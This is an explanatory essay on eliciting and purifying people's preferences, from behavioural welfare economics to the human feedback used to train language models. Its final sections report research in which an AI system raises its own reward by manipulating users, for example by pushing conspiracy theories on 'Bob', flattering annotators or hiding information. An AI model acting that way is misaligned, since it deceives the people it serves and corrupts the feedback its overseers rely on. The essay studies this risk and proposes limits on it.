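For example, some participants offered Birnbaum's gambles chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Suppose one of them takes X when all three are available. Because she chose X with Z available, Z P* X is false. The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but it doesn't rank X against Z. It therefore supports giving her X from the full set, but doesn't determine what to give her when only X and Z are available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any rule that makes finer distinctions sometimes overrules a person's choice.

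The planner also has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if the planner chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour is part of the option, because a red car is still red whoever picks it. A tick on the employee's form is an ancillary condition, because it plays no part once the officer chooses for her. The officer could remove the conflict by treating "flat A with a tick" and "flat A without a tick" as different options. But if he did this for every circumstance, each option would occur in only one question, and he couldn't use her answers to guide any other choice.

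The dinner guest example shows how ignoring reasons limits the rule. She chose nothing over the first apple in one case and the first apple over nothing in the other, so P* can't rank the two options. A host who understands her manners can put the last apple on her plate, because she wants it and only objects to taking it herself.

When choices conflict, a planner can get a ranking by excluding some of them, such as those people made when someone had confused or manipulated them. Bernheim and Rangel call this pruning. If the officer excludes the answer with the tick, the employee never chooses A when B is available in the remaining answers, so B P* A and he should rent B. But he needs a reason from outside her choices to exclude that answer instead of the others.

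### Removing the errors

Many behavioural economists would say the reason is that the tick's influence is an error. They try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, which their critics call preference purification. The statistical part can be simple. Suppose the employee compares many pairs like A and B, and the form ticks the larger flat in half of them and the smaller flat in the other half. She takes the larger flat 60% of the time when it has the tick and 20% of the time when the smaller one does. The officer can remove the effect of the tick in the same way as the effect of the screen layout. Her log odds of choosing the larger flat are 0.41 in the first case and −1.39 in the second. The midpoint, −0.49, is the difference in value without the tick. It gives a 38% chance of choosing the larger flat, so her purified preference is for the smaller one,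 and the officer would rent B.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell is inattentive and accepts whatever boxes are already ticked on a form, while the agent inside has consistent preferences that the planner tries to recover. They consider this picture psychologically and philosophically problematic.

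If the employee had perfect attention, memory and self-control, she would no longer leave a tick in place out of laziness, and she would never pick C over A. But she would still have to decide whether 20 more square metres are worth 20 more minutes of travel each way, and she couldn't settle that by reasoning better. She might care more about space on some days and about time on others without making a mistake on either. The figure of −0.49 would then be only the midpoint between two inclinations, and the officer would be wrong to call it her true preference.

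The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned several parts of this critique, including the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. He also questioned whether policy should help people choose instead of satisfying their purified preferences. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and his co-authors replied that Hausman's defence relies on an inner rational agent too. ("Econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economic theory.)

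Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers a way to keep purification without the inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. A planner who relies on structural rationality can check whether a person's attitudes are coherent without assuming that a flawless reasoner exists inside her.

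This seems a good answer to the psychological objection, but it leaves the officer with a problem. To be coherent, the employee can't rank both A above B and B above A at once, but she could give up either ranking. If nothing else in her attitudes favours one flat, there may be no fact about which one she would choose after correcting herself until she does so.

Purification therefore works best on mistakes that people would recognise, such as picking a combination of bets that was $10 worse than another. A planner could safely correct that choice, but has much less basis for correcting someone who has never decided how much of one thing she would give up for another.

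### Valuing opportunity

The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, proposed a different standard in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004). He values people's opportunity to get what they want, whether or not their wants are consistent over time. A set of options that contains everything in another set and something more offers at least as much opportunity. By this standard, {A, B} is better for the employee than {B} alone, however much her answers conflict.

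On this view, the officer should stop trying to find out which flat she really prefers. He should try to reserve both until she arrives and let her choose then. If the second reservation costs €200, he can ask whether she wants to pay for it. He shouldn't remove C from the list just because she has never chosen it, since that would deprive her of an opportunity if she changed her mind.

The criterion gives less guidance when someone else makes the final choice. If the officer can sign only one lease, he must compare {A} with {B}, and neither set contains the other. The criterion also doesn't distinguish a form with A already ticked from one with nothing ticked, because both offer the same flats, even though the employee may end up in a different flat depending on the form. It is even harder to apply to the lake, since residents can't each have their own clean-up plan, or to the kidney survey,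 where respondents choose for other people. It does give the officer a reason to avoid commitments that are hard to reverse. While the employee's answers conflict, he should prefer a three-month lease to a two-year one if the extra cost is reasonable.

A short lease would also let the officer ask the employee how happy she is in the flat. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim sees the appeal of measuring well-being directly but argues that attempts to do so run into serious conceptual difficulties. There is also a practical difficulty, because she can report only on the flat she got. If she says after three months that she is satisfied with B, the officer still doesn't know whether she would have been happier in A.

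### Earlier answers or later ones

Conflicts over time raise a further problem, because the person may have changed for the better or the worse. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who chooses x over y when the rewards are immediate, but y over x when she chooses in advance. Her choices alone don't show which one to trust. Some people would trust the advance choice, because temptation hasn't yet affected it. Others would trust the immediate choice, because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is near.

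Keswani and colleagues face the same question with the kidney survey, where some participants' models became simpler from session to session. Suppose that in the first session, the participant from the first example gives 0.4 to each child and 0.1 to each year of life gained. By the fifth session, she still gives 0.4 to each child but ignores years of life. Patient A would gain ten more years than Patient B, who has two more children, and they are otherwise alike.

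| Answers the hospital follows | Weight per year of life | V(A) − V(B) | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 0.10 | +0.2 | A |
| Fifth session | 0 | −0.8 | B |
| Average of the two | 0.05 | −0.3 | B |

If she ignored years of life because she was tired, the hospital should follow the first session and give the kidney to A. Keswani and colleagues suggest that we may be right to disregard such a change, because we want to know what people think after considering all the information. But if she thought about it and concluded that extra years shouldn't count, perhaps because counting them disadvantages older patients, her later answers express a better-formed view and the kidney should go to B. The same change in her weights can support either decision depending on its cause, which is a good reason to include a rest break and some held-out pairs in the survey.

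Averaging the two sessions gives years of life half their original weight, a view the participant may never have held. Averaging makes the most sense when her weights haven't changed and the sessions differ only through random error. Combining two sessions of equal length then reduces the standard error by about 29%.

An average can also be a reasonable bet if the hospital can't find out why she changed. Children counted equally in both sessions, so they can serve as a common unit. If she was tired, A is the better choice by the equivalent of half a child (0.2/0.4). If she learned, B is the better choice by the equivalent of two children (0.8/0.4). With p as the probability that she was tired, A is the better bet only if:

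p × 0.5 > (1 − p) × 2

This requires p to be above 80%. The calculation is the same as averaging the two sets of weights, with the first session given a share of p. Taking a plain average therefore means treating tiredness and learning as equally likely. It also means accepting that the two possible errors can offset each other in this way, which a hospital might reject when deciding who gets a kidney.

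The kidney data give only weak evidence about what changed. Models from different sessions agreed slightly less in their predictions when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12), as they would if some people's preferences drifted. For the group with unstable answers and unstable models, Keswani and colleagues report a much stronger correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift", the change in the weight given to each attribute. However, model shift is a running total of squared changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall, and it would rise even if a person's weights only fluctuated around the same values. The correlation is therefore no reason to think that this group's later answers are better than the earlier ones.

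The people whose models stayed complex throughout may not have formed their preferences yet. In that case, Keswani and colleagues would show them more pairs and follow the answers they eventually settle on. Alternatively, these people may want to weigh everything in each case because so much is at stake. Keswani and colleagues would then follow their current preferences and point out where their answers to repeated pairs disagree. Someone might never settle, so the survey needs a fixed limit on the number of questions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why people changed, and also have to ask for reasons.

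The most direct way to resolve a conflict is to ask which answer the person endorses on reflection. The researcher can show the participant what each set of weights would mean for several patients and ask which one the hospital should use. He shouldn't say which weights came from her latest session, because people often defend an answer just because they think it is theirs. She should also be free to reject both. He should wait a few days before asking, since Simon and colleagues found that some of the changes people make while deciding fade within a week.

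There is more reason to act on a considered answer than on the latest one, because the person has seen the conflict and tried to resolve it. But she constructs this answer too, and it may depend on which set of weights she sees first. The researcher can ask again a week later with the order reversed, and rely on her answer only if it stays the same. Reflection can also favor one side of a conflict. Someone who thinks calmly about tomorrow's temptation is in the same position as when she chose in advance, so she will tend to side with her earlier choice.

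The housing officer can use the same approach on a smaller scale. He can tell the employee that the tick meant nothing, show her both answers and ask which flat she wants. If she still can't decide by Friday, he should choose on other grounds, such as the notice period or the condition of the building, and tell her so. He shouldn't record his choice as her preference.

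## Human judgements collected to train AI systems

Developers train language models on people's judgements of the models' responses, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, or score a single response. A second program, the reward model, then learns to give each response a number that predicts the annotators' judgements, often using the logit model. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. This procedure assumes that annotators have a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling their answers recovers it when they disagree.

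Many researchers have criticised the third assumption, since people's disagreements may reflect different values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question the first two. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that when people were asked the same political questions months apart, their answers were often only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they are more worried about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

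### Four kinds of answer

They divide annotators' answers into four kinds. A non-attitude comes from an annotator who has no preference but has to answer. A constructed preference is one an annotator forms while answering. A measurement artefact comes from a problem with the task or with how the annotator did it, such as misunderstanding the scale. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values, even if she hasn't fully settled on it.

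Constructed preferences can be stable too, like those of the man who works out the yearly cost of every phone plan. What Ghafouri and colleagues propose to measure is consistency, with four checks. They ask whether an annotator gives similar answers:

- to the same item at different times
- to equivalent wordings
- when the order of the options changes
- to different items that involve the same value.

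Inconsistency over time suggests non-attitudes, and inconsistency between wordings suggests constructed preferences. Checking for these inconsistencies would not reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because each could answer consistently. Interviews about how annotators understand the criteria could reveal this difference.

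### The same reply scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues first applied the checks to PRISM, a dataset of human scores for language model replies that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. They found 44 cases in which the same annotator's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The average gap was 35 points.

| Kind of answer | Cases | Example | Suggested response |
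|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave the answer out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
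| Genuine preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these contradictions, not 57% of all scores. The researchers selected only pairs of scores at least 15 points apart, so the table doesn't show how often annotators contradict themselves. The researchers also report that 136 of 683 pairs with similar prompts were inconsistent, but in about half of those 136, the annotator was scoring different replies.

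The classification depends on the researchers' judgement. They classed large gaps on greetings as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them, so it is unsurprising that all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar small talk ended up in this group. Careless clicking could have produced the same scores. An annotator might also give a greeting 10 points because a better reply appears beside it, so researchers need to know what else was on the screen.

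A follow-up experiment could test some of these explanations. Offering "no preference" as an answer would show whether people score greetings only because they have to. Half of the annotators could judge whether the reply about Kanye West was balanced, and the other half whether it answered the question, before scoring it. Higher scores from the first group would be good evidence that people construct their scores from whatever they have just considered.

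### The same request in different words

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts. The scale ran from 0, with a question about today's weather in Seattle as an example, to 100, with a request for help with child trafficking as an example. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle of the range.

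Because nobody rated the same prompt twice, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three.

| Subject of both prompts | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
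| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One annotator rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. The averages also differ by 15 points, so the wording seems to have shifted ratings in one direction. The first prompt asked how to increase reactivity rapidly, and the second asked how to maximise power output. A single researcher decided that they were equivalent, but someone could reasonably regard the first as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering.

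For the app prompts, by contrast, more than a fifth of people gave very different ratings when the wording changed, but the averages are nearly the same. This could be random error, or the change could have raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. Having some annotators rate the same wording twice would help distinguish these explanations.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of harm prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair. Only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is surprisingly few for such a large average shift. This is too little evidence to estimate how strongly wording affects annotators in general.

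### Removing inconsistent annotators

To find out whether inconsistency affects pooled results, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they calculated this ratio for every theme in which she had rated at least five prompts:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

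A ratio well below 1 means she rated prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts picked at random. The researchers take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. However, prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. In the table, two invented annotators each rate five prompts about weapons and five about privacy, ordered from harmless to dangerous.

| Annotator | Weapons | Privacy | Inconsistency | Average rating |
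|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the topic | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Judges each request | 0, 10, 30, 60, 100 | 0, 10, 30, 60, 100 | 1.1 | 40 |

The first annotator gives the same rating to a question about buying a gun legally and a request for help smuggling guns, yet she counts as perfectly consistent. The second carefully distinguishes between requests but counts as no better than random. Removing the second annotator raises the average rating from 50 to 60, although she may be the better judge.

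The real data could contain the same bias. Annotators with higher inconsistency gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65), and the less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points lower than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But people who judge each request separately may find fewer of them harmful. If so, a filter based on this ratio would remove a legitimate view along with any noise.

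According to the paper's summary, filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts average ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the first figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Since the halves are about equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

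To reach verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and used a rating of 50 as the cutoff for harmful. The majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen is 11.3% of the 150 prompts, and the two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the published percentage may combine them. Splitting the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, especially with so many borderline prompts. Repeating the analysis with random halves would show how many.

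Age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted annotators' inconsistency, so checking the demographics of those who remain after filtering would not reveal the bias. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves reward models.

Repeating identical items, as they recommend, is a better basis for excluding people. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Suppose each annotator repeats 20 comparisons, and the researcher flags anyone who changes seven or more answers. This would catch about 94% of people who choose at random every time, and wrongly flag about 5% of those who choose their favourite nine times out of ten. Everyone should repeat the same comparisons, since people with harder ones will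 change more answers. The researcher should also report the results with and without the people flagged.

### Learning from weak preferences

Supporters of the usual method can accept that annotators are inconsistent. If an annotator chooses response A over B in 75% of contexts, a random utility model treats this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible, but they object that such a model doesn't distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from answers that depend on wording or order.

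Non-attitudes are the less serious problem if enough people answer. Suppose 60% of annotators with a view prefer A, but half of all annotators have no view and choose at random. A's share falls to 55%, so A still leads. With only five annotators, a majority would choose A 59% of the time, compared with 68% if everyone had a view. A larger sample would make the result more reliable. If nobody has a preference between two greetings, random choices will lead the reward model to score them about equally, which is correct.

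Collecting more judgements doesn't correct a systematic influence on them. Researchers can randomise which response appears on the left, but they can't randomise a confident tone, because it is part of the response. If annotators mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model will learn to favour confident responses.

Models that estimate a separate error rate for each annotator can reduce the influence of careless annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four kinds of answer need different treatment, and should not just be modelled as having different amounts of noise, and that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks. But they acknowledge that we don't yet know how much these problems affect finished language models.

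### When the system influences its own score

A language model can also earn a higher score by changing what people prefer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. In the standard model of a system that learns from rewards, one fixed function scores every action. The paper instead lets the score depend on the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. The designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge each action.

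In the main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would score each showing at −100 now, but at +100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. In the table, the system shows him the theories three times, and doing nothing scores zero.

| Who judges | Total score | What the system learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
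| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Show him conspiracy theories |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Show him conspiracy theories |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the second row. Standard training on human feedback may resemble the third, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A language model could then score higher by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

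Always using the person's initial preferences isn't safe either. If Bob already believed in conspiracies, the system would try to keep him believing in them even if he began to change his mind. In another example, a man wants to become a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans can prevent slow manipulation, but it can also encourage clickbait, which loses people's trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the system should aim for and find problems with all of them. The most cautious definition requires every version of the person to prefer the system's behaviour to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement.

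We can't tell from the scores alone whether an influence is bad. The same scores could describe a man who hates exercise until a coach gets him started, and many people would approve of that change. We also need to know how the preference changed, as with the kidney participant who stopped considering years of life. Carroll and colleagues support their argument with simple examples and a theorem about when a system that plans far enough ahead benefits from influencing people. The examples and theorem show how training could reward manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does.

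### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the idea that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want. They describe preferences as having several layers, from momentary wants to practical goals, identity and lasting values. The system would still try to improve people's well-being, but within five limits on how it may change them:

- Inner coherence: it shouldn't create too much conflict between the layers, for example by encouraging habits that undermine a person's longer-term goals.
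- Reflective endorsement: the person should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence: it shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: when it isn't sure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

These limits could work better together than separately. Bob would probably approve of his conversion afterwards, so reflective endorsement alone wouldn't protect him, but epistemic integrity would if the conspiracy theories were false.

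Bounded influence shows how much remains unclear. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences at each step with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They then add up the differences:

total influence = difference at step 1 + difference at step 2 + …

Suppose a woman wants to spend 60% of her reading time on long articles, and a news app permanently lowers that share to 55%. The difference is 5 percentage points every week, so the total reaches 50 after ten weeks, even though her preference changed only once. A drop of 50 points that lasted one week would give the same total. The measure therefore counts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. Kanwal and Tran also propose a limit on the difference at each step, but they leave the size of both limits open.

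Kanwal and Tran present a formal sketch and no experiments of their own. They cite a Facebook experiment with 689,003 people, in which changing what users saw altered the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised. These studies are evidence that online systems can influence people, but they don't show that a language model has changed the preferences of those who train it. Their framework also requires the system to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, feedback and language, so it faces the same elicitation problems as any survey.

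To test for this influence, researchers could randomly assign people to use the language model, a different one, or neither for a month. Everyone would judge the same set of responses before and after. If the model's users came to favour its style more than the other groups did, feedback from regular users would partly reflect the model's influence. To find out whether these users had learned something or had merely been persuaded, the researchers could show everyone an independent list of factual errors in the responses and ask for new scores. If the model's users had favoured responses with serious errors and lowered their scores after seeing the list, developers shouldn't train on the original scores.
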